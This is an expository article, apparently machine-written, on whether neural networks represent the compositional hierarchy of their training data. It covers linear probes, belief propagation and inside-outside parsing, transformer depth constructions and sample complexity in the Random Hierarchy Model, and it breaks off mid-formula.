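# Do Neural Networks Represent the Compositional Hierarchy of Their Training Data?

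## What it means for a network to track the hierarchy in its data

Compositional hierarchy is the arrangement of parts within larger parts, such as words within phrases and phrases within sentences. Much of the data used to train neural networks has this structure, but the network receives it flat, as a row of words or a grid of pixels. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside trained networks, ask whether a network that learns from this flat input represents the parts and how they are nested.

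*Lecture 7* (Shi, 2026) divides sentences like "A cat walked to the park" into a noun phrase ("a cat") and a verb phrase ("walked to the park"). It then divides the verb phrase into "walked" and "to the park", and continues down to single words. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues, 2023) similarly divides a picture into face, body and background, the face into eyes, nose, mouth and ears, and those into edges. The input contains no symbols or pixels that stand for the larger parts, such as the verb phrase or the face.

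In a well-known review for *Nature*, LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) wrote that many natural signals are "compositional hierarchies" and that deep networks exploit this. In images, edges form motifs, motifs form parts and parts form objects, and they described networks whose successive layers typically detect roughly that series. The claim about the networks does not follow from the claim about the data. *Deep Learning and Hierarchical Generative Models* (Mossel, 2016) gave the claim about the data a precise form. In Mossel's models, a tree generates the data. Each node passes an altered copy of its content to its children, and the learner must label the leaves. Mossel proved that in some of these models an algorithm limited to simple statistics of the labelled data can do no better than guess, while an efficient algorithm that exploits richer correlations succeeds. Mossel added that the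 models were not appropriate for images or language.

The question matters for finding goals inside models because a goal or plan would also be an abstract hidden variable that governs many outputs. A method that cannot recover hidden variables researchers already know about deserves little trust on unknown ones. Even successful recovery would not be enough to show that a model plans. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) points out that a model's internal information about future events may reflect anticipation, or serve the current prediction, without amounting to planning.

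### Layers, activations and the residual stream

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another through a series of processing steps called layers. In a typical layer, each unit takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the layer before and passes the result through a simple non-linear function, often one that replaces negative values with zero. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time, over many examples, to reduce the error of the final output. The numbers that the units produce for a given input are called activations, and no engineer assigns them a meaning. Together, the activations at one layer are the network's representation of the input at that layer.

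Most large language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a starting vector. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) describe a residual stream, which is a running vector at each token position, equal to the starting vector plus everything the layers have added so far. Each layer reads from the stream through a linear map and adds its result back in. Attention layers move information between positions, and in models that predict the next token, they can draw only on the current position and earlier ones. The remaining layers work on each position separately.

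Information that a layer writes to the residual stream stays there unless a later layer removes it, so a researcher who finds a variable at layer ten cannot conclude that layer ten computed it.

### A toy grammar

A context-free grammar is a set of rules that each rewrite one symbol as a short string of symbols, whatever surrounds it. The formal definition, as Singh (2024), in *Natural Language Processing*, sets it out, needs a finite alphabet of observed symbols, a separate set of hidden symbols, the rules, and a start symbol. Here is a very small example, in which the bar separates two alternatives of equal probability:

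```
S → A B | B A
A → a b | c d
B → a c | d b
```

To produce a string, begin with the root S and pick one of its rules, say A B. Then pick a rule for each of the two hidden symbols, say a b for A and d b for B. The result is the string a b d b, and the tree of choices behind it is its generative hierarchy:

```
level 3            S
                /     \
level 2        A       B
              / \     / \
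level 1      a   b   d   b
```

The network receives only level 1 as input. The nodes above it are latent variables that shape the data. The root is always S, so only the choice of rule varies there. Choosing between two rules at the root and at each of the two hidden symbols below it gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible strings, out of the 256 that four tokens could form.

Suppose a network must predict the last token of a string. After `a b a` the answer is always `c`, and after `a c a` it is always `b`. The third token is the same in both strings, so the difference must come from the first pair. The pair `a b` comes from A, which forces the second pair to come from B, and the only B pair that begins with `a` is `a c`. Starting with `c d` instead of `a b` gives the same prediction, because `c d` also comes from A. Pairs with the same parent are synonyms, and a representation that barely changes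 when one synonym replaces another has synonymic invariance.

A network could also predict perfectly here by memorising eight strings, with nothing inside it that corresponds to A or B. When the grammar is this small, perfect output is weak evidence about what is inside the network, so researchers use larger grammars. Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026), in *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, trained a transformer on 32-token strings from a grammar with eight rules per symbol, which allows about 10²⁸ strings for each root symbol.

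Single tokens in the toy grammar also give clues about the symbols above them. A pair that begins with c must come from A, and one that begins with d must come from B, though one that begins with a could come from either. The grammar includes these clues deliberately. Cagnetta and colleagues note that gradient-based training cannot efficiently learn the parity problem, in which no single symbol gives any information about the hidden one.

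### Hierarchies that researchers build and hierarchies that they ascribe

Synthetic data such as the Random Hierarchy Model, a family of grammars with randomly drawn rules, is useful because whoever writes the grammar knows the hidden symbols behind every string. Researchers can therefore check exactly whether a network's internals agree with those symbols.

Natural text does not come labelled with its true structure. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) opens its chapter on parsing with Groucho Marx's line about having shot an elephant "in my pajamas", after which he wonders how the elephant got into them. The first sentence has two possible trees, but the second becomes apparent only when the joke continues. Linguists also use different kinds of tree: some group words into phrases, while others link each word directly to the word it depends on. When a study reports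 that a language model's activations match the syntax of English, it has compared them with trees that analysts assigned to the text. A mismatch might mean that the network lacks the structure or that the analysts chose the wrong tree, and a match might come from something else that correlates with the annotation. Cagnetta and Acevedo describe the true latent structure of real data as unknown, and consider how to apply synthetic results to it quantitatively an open problem.

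Evolutionary descent generates DNA sequences along a tree, so their hierarchy is neither an analyst's interpretation nor a laboratory invention. This is partly why Mossel drew the models from evolution. Sentences and photographs have no tree that is as well established.

### How a linear probe works

The standard instrument is the linear probe, a simple linear model that a researcher trains to read a chosen variable from a network's activations while leaving the network itself alone. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compare probes to thermometers placed at many points at once. If h is the vector of activations at some layer, the probe computes

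softmax(Wh + b)

where W is a matrix, b is a vector, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities that add up to one. Training adjusts only W and b. For the toy grammar, a researcher would collect activations at the second token of each string, label them A or B according to the hidden symbol above, train the probe on some of them and test it on the others.

A probe can score 75% on a network that has done no computation, so the baseline should be 75% rather than the 50% expected from guessing. Before any attention layer has acted, the stream at the second position holds only the second token. That token determines the answer half the time, since d means A and c means B. The rest of the time the token is b and both answers are equally likely, so the probe is right in half of those cases.

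A probe can reach 100% accuracy even when the network has formed no symbol for A or B. Suppose an attention layer only copies the first token into the stream beside the second. The probe can score the first token 0 for a, 1 for c and −2 for d, and the second token 1 for b, −1 for c and 0 for d. The two scores add up to 1 for both A pairs and −1 for both B pairs, so the probe separates A from B perfectly. To distinguish this network from one that has formed the symbols, one would have to check for synonymic invariance, that is, whether the A pairs a b and c d lead to nearly the same activations.

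No layer can add information about the input that the input did not already contain. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that, under a mild assumption, a language model's word vectors hold exactly as much information about a linguistic property as the original sentence. It concludes that researchers should use the best probe they can find, without artificial limits. Alain and Bengio start from the same inequality but conclude that layers make information easier to use. They compare a photograph of a lion with a dump of raw file data that contains at least as much information, and observe that only the photograph would let a person react in time. For questions about hierarchy, their view seems more useful and supports using linear probes, because a transformer's layers also read the residual stream through linear maps. The next layer could therefore directly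 pick up any variable that a linear probe can read.

### Four claims

"The network represents the hierarchy" can mean at least four things, which ask for progressively more evidence:

1. A probe can decode a latent variable from the activations. In the toy grammar, it recovers A or B.
2. The levels of the tree appear in order across the layers, with lower symbols readable in earlier layers than the symbols above them.
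3. The geometry of the activations mirrors the tree. The first two tokens of a string are two steps apart in the tree and the middle two are four steps apart, and distances between their vectors follow suit.
4. The network uses the structure to produce its output. If a researcher changes the internal record of the first pair from A to B, the prediction after a b a switches from c to b.

Probing can show only that information is decodable from a network. Belinkov (2021) explains in *Probing Classifiers* that researchers train the probe after the network, so the probe's success doesn't show whether the network uses the same information. Belinkov describes experiments in which a linguistic property had the same value in all of the network's training examples, making it useless for the task, yet probes could still learn to predict it.

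Showing that a network's layers represent the levels of a hierarchy in order requires measurements at every layer and a tree with several levels. The toy grammar is too shallow because its root choice and its first hidden symbol determine each other, so a probe that decodes one also decodes the other. Better predictions of the final answer at deeper layers are not enough either. Alain and Bengio probed ResNet-50, an image classifier, and saw the error on its classes fall almost steadily from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block they list, but they measured no intermediate level. Cagnetta and Acevedo could test order properly because they knew all 63 nodes of each tree. Their transformer's first layer encoded level-2 symbols at the positions where pairs close, and its second layer encoded level-3 symbols at the close of each group of four. In the third and fourth layers, the one-to-one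 match between layers and levels became less clean.

To test the geometric claim, researchers fit a map under which distances between activation vectors approximate distances in a tree. The structural probe does this for syntax. *H-Probes* (2026) applies the approach to language models working on reasoning problems. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it recovers tree distance and depth better than shuffled baselines do. On a second benchmark, HiBench, distance is harder to recover and interventions have mixed effects. Like other probes, a map of this kind has its own parameters to fit, so it may recover a tree-like shape that the network does not use.

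Only an intervention, a deliberate change to the activations, can test whether a model uses a feature. One version, which *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) credits to Elazar and colleagues, removes the directions from which a probe reads the feature and measures how much worse the model performs. Philosophers have arrived at a similar requirement. In *Representation in large language models*, Yetman (2025) says an internal state represents something if it carries information about that thing, the system can exploit the information, doing so enables robust behaviour, and the state plays a part in the mechanism behind the behaviour. Decodability meets only the first of these conditions. A street map of Toronto, for example, carries information about the ink at the factory that printed it, but it does not represent ink for someone using it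 to find their way through the city.

Even a very small network can show a gap between what probes can decode and what the network uses. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on nested brackets, where each closing bracket must match the most recent unclosed opener. Probes recovered nesting depth and tree distances, yet deleting the corresponding directions from the residual stream barely affected accuracy. Blocking attention from a closing bracket to its matching opener cut accuracy on long-distance pairs by about 97 percentage points, while blocking a randomly chosen link cut it by only 1.4 points. The networks therefore depend on the nesting, but mostly through which tokens they attend to and much less through the geometry that the probes recovered. Further interventions indicated that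 this geometry does help steer attention. The task may also favour a large gap, since a single matching token determines each answer. A task that required several latent variables at once might show a smaller gap.

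## Theory: what accurate prediction on tree-structured data requires

Anyone who knows the grammar behind a dataset can calculate the best possible prediction for every string before training any network. The calculation also shows which facts about the hidden tree the prediction depends on, so researchers know what to look for in a network's activations.

### Belief propagation on the toy grammar

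When every string has the same tree shape, the exact method for prediction is belief propagation, which passes messages along the branches of the tree. Each message is a list of numbers, one for each symbol a node might hold, and summarises what the tokens on one side of a branch imply about that node. Garnier-Brun, Mézard and colleagues (2024) point out in *How Transformers Learn Structured Data* that the amount of computation grows only in proportion to the size of the tree.

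In the toy grammar, where A yields `a b` or `c d` and B yields `a c` or `d b`, the token after `a b a` is always `c`. Belief propagation computes this in two passes. The first pass sends evidence up the tree. A produces `a b` with probability 1/2 and B never does, so the message from the first pair is 1/2 for A and 0 for B. In the second pair, only the opening `a` is visible. A and B are equally likely to produce a pair that begins with `a`, so this token does not distinguish between them.

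Evidence then passes down the tree. The second pair comes from B if the root chose A B (probability 1/2) and the first pair came from A (weight 1/2), which gives B a weight of 1/4. The second pair comes from A if the root chose B A (probability 1/2) and the first pair came from B (weight 0), which gives A a weight of 0. Rescaling these weights to add up to one gives B a probability of 1. The calculation uses the visible `a` only at the last step, so that it is not counted twice. B yields `a c` with probability 1/2, so `c` gets a weight of 1 × 1/2. The token `b` could follow `a` only under A, so it gets a weight of 0 × 1/2. After rescaling, `c` has probability 1.

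For rules that produce pairs, the two kinds of update are:

```
up:    u(z)       = Σ P(z → x y) · u_left(x) · u_right(y)     summed over x, y
down:  d_right(y) = Σ d(z) · P(z → x y) · u_left(x)           summed over z, x
```

Here u(z) measures how well symbol z explains the tokens below a node, and d(z) measures how well z fits all the other tokens. *A Theory of Platonic Representations in Language Models* (Doshi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives both updates for any number of children.

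The toy grammar is so symmetrical that its predictions are always either certain or tied. Suppose instead that A yields `a b` three times out of four, and that the only token so far is `a`. A produces `a` first with probability 3/4 and B does so with probability 1/2, so the probability of A rises to 0.6. The next token is then `b` with probability 0.6 and `c` with probability 0.4. An optimal predictor therefore needs the probabilities of the hidden symbols, which a single best guess at the tree would not provide.

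A perfect next-token predictor does not need to infer the symbol at every node. In the Random Hierarchy Model, the root can hold any of several symbols, but a grammar with many root symbols and a few rules for each generates the same strings as a grammar with one root symbol and all of those rules. Doshi and colleagues use this equivalence to leave the root out of their calculation. The predictor can therefore ignore the root, even though it is the most abstract variable in the tree. If a probe fails to find the root symbol, the network is not necessarily defective.

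### When the shape of the tree varies

Natural sentences have trees of different shapes, so a predictor has to work out where the constituents are as well as what they are. A constituent is a run of neighbouring tokens that all descend from one hidden symbol. The inside-outside algorithm solves both problems together, and it simplifies to belief propagation when the tree's shape is fixed.

The algorithm computes two quantities for each hidden symbol X and each span of tokens from position i to position j. The inside probability α(X, i, j) is the probability that X expands into exactly those tokens. The outside probability β(X, i, j) is the probability of generating all the other tokens with X filling the gap. For rules that produce two symbols, Zhao, Panigrahi and colleagues (2023), in *Do Transformers Parse while Predicting the Masked Word?*, give the standard inside recursion:

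```
α(X, i, j) = Σ P(X → Y Z) · α(Y, i, k) · α(Z, k+1, j)
             summed over Y, Z and every cut point k from i to j−1
```

The inside recursion starts from single tokens and builds up to the whole string, trying every way of cutting each span in two, or in three for a rule with three symbols. The outside pass then runs from the root down and combines each parent's outside probability with the inside probabilities of the siblings. Multiplying the inside and outside probabilities of X over a span gives the probability that the grammar produces this string with X over that span. Dividing by the total probability of the string gives the probability that X covers the span, given the string.

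Adding one rule to the toy grammar shows why the outside pass matters. If B can also yield `c a b`, and each of B's three rules has probability 1/3, what follows `c a b a`?

The run `c a b` is a B, with an inside probability of 1/3. The `a b` within it could also be an A, with an inside probability of 1/2, so inside probability alone favors the wrong constituent. If the A were real, the final pair would have to be a B, and the next token would be `c`. But no rule produces a lone `c` beside an A, so the A's outside probability is 0, and so is the product of its inside and outside probabilities. For the B, the root must expand to B A and that A must begin with `a`, which gives an outside probability of 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 and a product of 1/12. The final pair is therefore an A, and the next token is certainly `b`.

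*Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside—Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models* (Parley, 2026) studies this problem in a larger synthetic grammar, where each hidden symbol produces either two or three others. Three steps of these rules allow 1,872 tree shapes. Parley calculates how much uncertainty remains about the last token when it is predicted from only the two before it. With eight symbols per level, and a quarter of all possible pairs and triples grammatical, the uncertainty is equivalent to a choice among about 3.4 equally likely tokens, compared with two if the tree were fixed.

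Most of this ambiguity is local. In Parley's grammars, the complete string almost always has only one tree, as long as no more than about three-eighths of the possible combinations are grammatical. A predictor that knows all the rules then does almost as well as it would with fixed trees, but it has to do a harder calculation, so low error doesn't show which calculation a network performs. Where a complete sentence still has two trees, as Groucho Marx's does, the algorithm keeps both and weights them by probability.

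### From steps to layers

Let L be the number of rule applications between the root and a token, which is one fewer than the number of levels. The toy grammar has L = 2.

Doshi and colleagues convert belief propagation into a hypothetical network that carries out one step per layer. The first L − 1 layers compute the upward messages, one level at a time, and keep the earlier messages for use in the downward pass. The next L layers compute the downward messages, the last of which is the distribution over the next token. The network therefore has 2L − 1 layers, with the most abstract beliefs in the middle. For the toy grammar, this gives one upward step and two downward steps, as in the worked example.

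*How Transformers Represent Hierarchies* (Zhou, Wang and Yang, 2026) found a shorter computation for fixed trees. If the tree's shape never changes, a token's position alone determines which earlier subtrees matter and where their messages are. Each downward update feeds directly into the next, so the whole downward pass is one fixed function of the upward messages, which a single transformer block can compute. Doshi and colleagues count L + 1 steps for this shorter computation, one more than the tally above suggests. A network that uses it should hold its most abstract information just before the output, not halfway through.

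When a grammar produces trees of varying shapes, the location of the relevant subtrees depends on the tokens, so the shortcut no longer works. Doshi and colleagues conclude from experiments that such grammars require the full scheme. Parley conjectures that L + 1 layers are the minimum, after failing to train three-layer transformers to the optimum on a grammar with L = 3, where the full scheme would take five. The failed training doesn't prove that three layers are too few, so the minimum remains unknown.

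Other constructions trade depth against width. Garnier-Brun and colleagues show that L blocks are enough to fill in a masked token in a fixed tree. Their network computes the equivalent of the downward messages during the upward pass, which requires extra memory at each token that grows with the square of the number of symbols. Zhao and colleagues allow any tree shape, but the number of layers in their construction depends on sentence length, not tree depth. The table compares the counts for a binary tree with L = 4, which has 16 tokens.

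| Construction | Layers | Condition or cost |
|---|---|---|
| Doshi and colleagues, full scheme | 7 | One step of belief propagation per layer |
| Zhou, Wang and Yang, shortcut | 5 | Fixed tree shape |
| Garnier-Brun and colleagues | 4 | Fixed tree shape, extra memory per token |
| Zhao and colleagues | 31 | One attention head per hidden symbol in every layer |

The last of these becomes very large on real text. Zhao and colleagues took a grammar of English with 1,600 hidden symbols from the Penn Treebank, a collection of sentences that linguists annotated with trees. For a sentence of the treebank's average length, 25 words, exact inside-outside would need about 50 layers with 1,600 attention heads each. BERT, a model trained to fill in masked words, has 12 layers with 12 heads each. An approximate version with 15 heads per layer still recovered much of the structure. It scored about 71,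 against 79 for the exact algorithm, on a measure that combines the share of its constituents that were right with the share of the true ones it found.

Zhao and colleagues also proved that inside-outside achieves the lowest possible error at filling in masked words, whatever the grammar. However, if standard conjectures in complexity theory hold, transformers with a fixed number of layers cannot even decide whether a string is grammatical for context-free grammars in general. *Context-free Recognition with Transformers* (2026) avoids this limit by running the same layers repeatedly. The number of repetitions grows only with the logarithm of the input length, but the padding required grows with the sixth power of that length.

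### A construction with linearly separable symbols

*An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars* (Nandakumar, Qu and colleagues, 2026) constructs a transformer from which a linear probe could read the grammar's hidden symbols. A proof that a transformer can run a parsing algorithm does not necessarily imply this. The grammars in the paper have no recursion, every branch has the same number of rule steps, and all the rules for a given symbol have the same length.

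The network has L transformer blocks followed by 5L + 7 feedforward layers (27 when L = 4), which process each position separately. Each attention head handles one tree shape and gathers the symbols that form a complete group under that shape. A feedforward network looks up the group in a memorised list of rules and writes the parent symbol into a coordinate reserved for the next level, while the residual stream preserves the levels below. The feedforward layers after the blocks then work down from the top of the tree to find which tokens could come next. Different symbols have their own indicator neurons, so a linear readout can tell them apart.

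The theorem requires only that the network give almost no probability to impossible tokens, which is a weaker condition than accurate prediction. After `a b` in the toy grammar, a network that always predicted `a` and never `d` would meet this condition, although both are equally likely. Attention in the construction depends only on position, and the network's width grows with the number of tree shapes, so Nandakumar and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are loose for something like the Penn Treebank. They also give each symbol its own direction, whereas trained models seem to pack more features into a layer than it has dimensions. Most importantly, they chose the weights themselves, so the result establishes that a transformer can hold a linearly readable hierarchy, but not that a network that predicts well must hold one.

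### Belief states in the residual stream

Evidence that training can produce linear beliefs comes from a simpler kind of data. A hidden Markov model moves at random between hidden states and emits a token with each move. The belief state is the probability of each hidden state given the tokens so far. If η is the current belief, written as a row of probabilities, then after token x it becomes

η′ = η T⁽ˣ⁾ / (η T⁽ˣ⁾ **1**)

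The matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ holds the probability of emitting x while moving from each state to each other state, **1** is a column of ones, and the division makes the new probabilities add up to one. This update is the upward pass of belief propagation on a chain instead of a branching tree.

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained small transformers to predict the next token from such processes. One process, Mess3, has three hidden states, so beliefs about its current state can be drawn as points in a triangle, where they form a fractal. A linear map from the 64-dimensional residual stream at the final layer reproduced the fractal closely. When they shuffled the pairing of activations and beliefs, the mapped points collapsed to the centre of the triangle.

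The fractal is weaker evidence than it looks. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* that beliefs in Mess3 are linearly equivalent to next-token probabilities, so no linear probe can distinguish a network that tracks hidden states from one that tracks only next-token probabilities.

Shai and colleagues' other process is more informative. It emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if exactly one of the first two was 1. The first bit doesn't change the odds of the second, but a predictor needs it to predict the third. Distances between the network's representations matched distances between belief states (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit) much better than they matched distances between next-token predictions (R² = 0.31). The network had therefore kept information that didn't help it predict the next token.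 However, no single layer contained this pattern of distances, and the researchers recovered it only by joining the activations of all the layers.

Balcells and colleagues extended the work to six open language models, which they prompted with 20,000-token sequences of letters from 40 hidden Markov models. At the best layer, linear probes recovered the belief states with an R² between 0.83 and 0.99. When they replaced the activations along the probe's directions with values encoding the right belief, predictions stayed about as good as before, while values encoding an unrelated belief made them much worse. Accuracy alone would not have shown any of this, because on the study's four main example processes, Qwen3.5-9B predicted about as well as a simple rule that uses only the last 4 to 11 tokens.

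None of these processes is a grammar with branching trees. Shai and colleagues note that a hidden Markov model with infinitely many states can generate even nested brackets, but this fact about the data is not evidence about trained networks. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) calls it an open question whether similar geometry arises for natural-language variables such as syntactic role. It reports one cluster of features for which both prediction and intervention support the presence of such geometry.

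### How far the argument from optimality goes

Near-perfect prediction partly supports the conclusion that a model represents the hidden variables. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) gives the probability of any future string, given the belief η, as η T **1**, where T is now the product of the matrices for the tokens in that string. The belief state therefore contains everything needed for later predictions. Conversely, a predictor that carries only a running summary of the past will eventually predict worse if it merges two histories with different futures. In the toy grammar, it has to distinguish `a b` from `a c`, but it can safely merge the synonyms `a b` and `c d`.

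Shai and colleagues observe that this result applies directly to recurrent networks, which carry such a summary, but much less obviously to transformers. At the third token of the toy string, a transformer can still attend to the first two, so it need not have worked out A by the end of the first pair. Accurate prediction also does not determine a unique set of hidden variables, because infinitely many hidden Markov models can generate the same data. An optimal predictor must distinguish contexts that give different probabilities for future tokens, but these distinctions need not match the symbols in the researcher's grammar.

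The theory also leaves open the format in which a network represents its beliefs. A hidden Markov model can represent a grammar of limited depth if its states list all the unfinished symbols, but Nandakumar and colleagues note that the number of states grows exponentially with depth. With 16 symbols per level and L = 4, a belief over those states could need about 16⁴ = 65,536 numbers, while the upward messages of belief propagation fit into four lists of 16. Both support the same predictions. But computing the larger vector from the messages involves multiplying beliefs together, which a linear probe cannot do, so a probe might find one of them in a network and miss the other. Shai and colleagues also cite a transformer with hand-set weights that solves the three-bit task perfectly but has no linear belief geometry. Experiments have found such a geometry in trained networks, but the theory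 of optimal prediction did not guarantee it.

Optimal prediction does not determine the choice of layer either. Doshi and colleagues had to choose how long their hypothetical network would retain messages after using them. They halved the messages at each further layer because this best matched their trained transformers, but any other choice would have produced the same final predictions.

Training may not reach the optimum. Transformers trained on synthetic grammars often come close to these algorithms, and Doshi and colleagues found both the full scheme and the shortcut, depending on the training data. But learning the upper levels may improve prediction only slightly, so a network could miss the most abstract rules entirely and still look accurate. In Parley's formula for fixed trees, with eight symbols per level, three children per node and a quarter of the possible triples grammatical,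 a predictor that knows only the lowest level of rules is left with about 2 candidates for the last token. Adding the next level of rules reduces this to about 1.42, and adding the top level reduces it to about 1.30. The middle level therefore lowers the loss on that token by about 0.34 nats, and the top level by only about 0.09.

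## How much data a network needs to learn a synthetic hierarchy

Whether a network learns to predict almost optimally depends partly on how many training examples it gets. Cagnetta and colleagues designed the Random Hierarchy Model (RHM) to measure how many it needs. In the RHM, the experimenter controls the depth of the hierarchy and the number of rules.

### The model and its central result

An RHM has n_c classes, v symbols in the vocabulary of each level, m rules for each symbol, s symbols on the right-hand side of each rule, and L rounds of rule application. Generation works as in the toy grammar, but starts from a randomly chosen class and produces a string of s^L tokens. The tokens are at level 1 and the class label is at level L + 1. The experimenter draws the rules at random once and keeps them fixed for the whole dataset. No two symbols may share an expansion, so a group of s symbols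 has at most one possible parent. In the basic task, the network must predict the class from the string.

When n_c = m = v = 8, s = 2 and L = 3, each string has 8 tokens and its tree contains 7 choices of rule, so the grammar generates 8 × 8⁷ = 16,777,216 different strings. A vocabulary of 8 allows exactly that many 8-token strings, so the grammar excludes none of them, and the hierarchy is visible only in which label each string gets.

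Cagnetta and colleagues trained convolutional networks, which apply the same weights to each group of s neighbouring symbols, with L + 1 layers. They counted the task as learned once the test error fell below a tenth of the error of random guessing. The number of examples this took followed a simple law:

P* ≈ n_c m^L

For the case above, the law gives 8 × 8³ = 4,096 examples, or one in every 4,096 possible inputs. The law describes a trend across many settings and holds best for large m, so 4,096 is an estimate, not a sharp threshold. Adding a level would double the length of the strings and square the number of possible inputs, but multiply the number of examples needed by only 8.

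Deep fully connected networks, in which every unit takes input from the whole layer below, also learned the task. With s = 2, they needed about 2^L times as many examples as convolutional networks, whose architecture mirrors the tree.

### Synonymic sensitivity

To find out how the networks solved the task, Cagnetta and colleagues measured synonymic invariance directly. They defined the synonymic sensitivity of layer k to swaps at level l as

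```
            average of ‖f_k(x) − f_k(P_l x)‖²
S_{k,l}  =  ─────────────────────────────────
              average of ‖f_k(x) − f_k(y)‖²
```

Here f_k(x) is the list of activations at layer k for input x, P_l x is the same input with every group of s symbols at level l replaced by a random synonym, and y is an unrelated input. A value of 0 means that the replacement leaves the layer's activations unchanged, and 1 means that it changes them as much as an unrelated input would.

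In a four-layer network trained on the grammar with 16.8 million strings, layer l + 1 became insensitive to swaps at level l. Layer 2 stopped distinguishing between pairs of tokens with the same parent, and layer 3 did the same for pairs of level-2 symbols. This happened at the training-set size where the test error fell. When the researchers varied the grammar and divided each training-set size by n_c m^L, the curves for layer 2 coincided.

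The invariance appears one layer late because a single linear map usually cannot produce it. To give all m synonyms of each of v parents the same score, the map must satisfy v(m − 1) equations with only v × s weights, or 56 equations with 16 weights in this example. The toy grammar has only two rules per symbol, so the probe described earlier could give both A pairs a score of 1 with a simple sum.

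Low sensitivity needs to be paired with a second measurement, since a layer that had discarded all information about the tokens would also have a sensitivity of 0. The low test error in these experiments rules that out, because the network could not classify the strings without information about the hidden symbols.

### Where n_c m^L comes from

A learner can discover synonyms, which are pairs with the same parent, by counting how often each pair occurs with each class. Two synonyms occur equally often in any given class, because the rest of the tree does not depend on which rule expanded the parent. Pairs with different parents usually occur at different rates, because the rules are random. The sample complexity is the number of examples needed for these differences to exceed the sampling noise.

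Within one class, L successive choices among m rules decide which pair appears at a given position, so m^L routes lead from the class to that position. They end in mv different pairs, an average of m^L/(mv) routes per pair. Because the rules are random, the actual number differs from pair to pair, by about 1/√(m^L/(mv)) of the average. In the example, 512 routes lead to 64 pairs, an average of 8 per pair, so the variation is about 35%.

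Now suppose that the training set has P examples. About P/(n_c m v) of them belong to a given class and show a given pair at that position, and chance makes this count vary by a relative amount of 1/√(P/(n_c m v)). With 512 examples, the expected count is 1 and the noise is about 100%, far above the signal. With 4,096 examples, the expected count is 8 and the noise is 35%. Signal and noise are equal when

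m^L/(mv) = P/(n_c m v), which gives P = n_c m^L.

The vocabulary size cancels because increasing it reduces the number of routes and the number of examples in the same proportion. This version of the argument treats the routes as independent, but Cagnetta and colleagues get the same result from the full calculation when n_c and m are large.

Cagnetta and colleagues analysed how gradient descent can use the detectable correlations in a two-layer network that reads a single group of s tokens and has a separate input for each possible group. The first gradient step changes the weights for a group by an amount that depends only on how often the group occurs with each class. With enough data, the weights for synonymous groups change by the same amount, and the hidden units then respond to those groups identically. The analysis covers one step on one part of the input, so it explains how this invariance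 can start but does not describe the full training of a deep network.

Malach and Shalev-Shwartz (2018) had earlier used repeated clustering to recover a hierarchy, in *A Provably Correct Algorithm for Deep Learning that Actually Works*. They studied images that a tree of patches generates level by level. Their algorithm trains a shallow network on the patches, clusters the patches that the network maps close together, replaces each patch with its cluster, and repeats this one level up. They proved that it classifies such images correctly under strong assumptions, which they did not claim were realistic for natural images. On CIFAR, a collection of small photographs, it still performed about as well as an ordinary convolutional network. Cagnetta and colleagues calculated that adding explicit clustering reduces the number of training examples needed on the RHM to √n_c m^L, or about 1,450 in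 the worked case. They left open whether standard training can learn from as few.

Ren, Dandi and colleagues (2026) later proved, in *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining*, that a deep convolutional network with L layers can learn an RHM from roughly m^L examples. Their proof trains one layer at a time and assumes that the designer knows s, so that the network groups the tokens correctly. Training this way works because the label correlates with the lowest-level groups, so the bottom layer can learn something useful before the layers above it have learned anything. Each layer learns a substitute that serves the same purpose as the exact rules, which labels and strings alone cannot identify in general. This gives reason to expect that a trained network will group synonyms together, but not that it will keep a separate variable for each symbol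 in the written grammar.

### When networks fail to learn the hierarchy

Cagnetta and colleagues found that shallow networks, with two fully connected layers, needed a number of examples proportional to the number of possible inputs to learn the RHM. That number grows exponentially with the length of the string, but their experiments did not observe this growth because they varied only the vocabulary and kept the strings at four tokens. Ren and colleagues proved that deep networks succeed, but the failure of shallow ones remains a conjecture.

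Depth does not help if the network's features don't change during training. With a certain scaling of its weights, a very wide network can fit the training data while its hidden features barely move from their random initial values. In this "lazy" regime, training only reweights those features. Cagnetta and colleagues trained lazy networks whose architecture matched the tree exactly, and the networks' test error did not approach zero even when the training set contained nearly every possible input. On small training sets, though, lazy networks improved just as fast as ordinary ones, since fixed features can capture some of the correlation between groups of tokens and labels. Above-chance accuracy on hierarchical data is therefore poor evidence that a network has begun to represent the hierarchy.

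Ordinary deep networks also fail when the rules leave no correlation between parts of the input and the label. Cagnetta and colleagues constructed grammars in which every group of symbols, at every level, occurs equally often with every class. The parity problem is the smallest case. The tree was the same as before and the networks had the right depth, but their error stayed close to chance even after they had trained on more than 90% of all possible inputs, particularly when v was larger than 2. The random rules of the RHM therefore matter because they almost guarantee that parts correlate with labels. Without those correlations, a network can fail to learn a hierarchy that is fully present in the data.

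### Predicting tokens instead of labels

In classification, the network learns all levels at the same training-set size. The lowest rules are the hardest to find because they are furthest from the label. Once the network has grouped the tokens into level-2 symbols, pairs of those symbols are one step closer to the label, so by the same counting argument the network needs only n_c m^(L−1) examples to group them. In the worked case that is 512 examples, and the network already has eight times that many.

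Language models predict tokens, which are at the bottom of the tree. Cagnetta and Wyart (2024), in *Towards a theory of how the structure of language is acquired*, asked networks to predict the last token of an RHM string from the others. The useful clues are now correlations between the last token and earlier ones, and these weaken with every rule that separates them. If the lowest node above both tokens is at level k, detecting the correlation takes about

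P ≈ v m^(2k−3) / (1 − m/v^(s−1))

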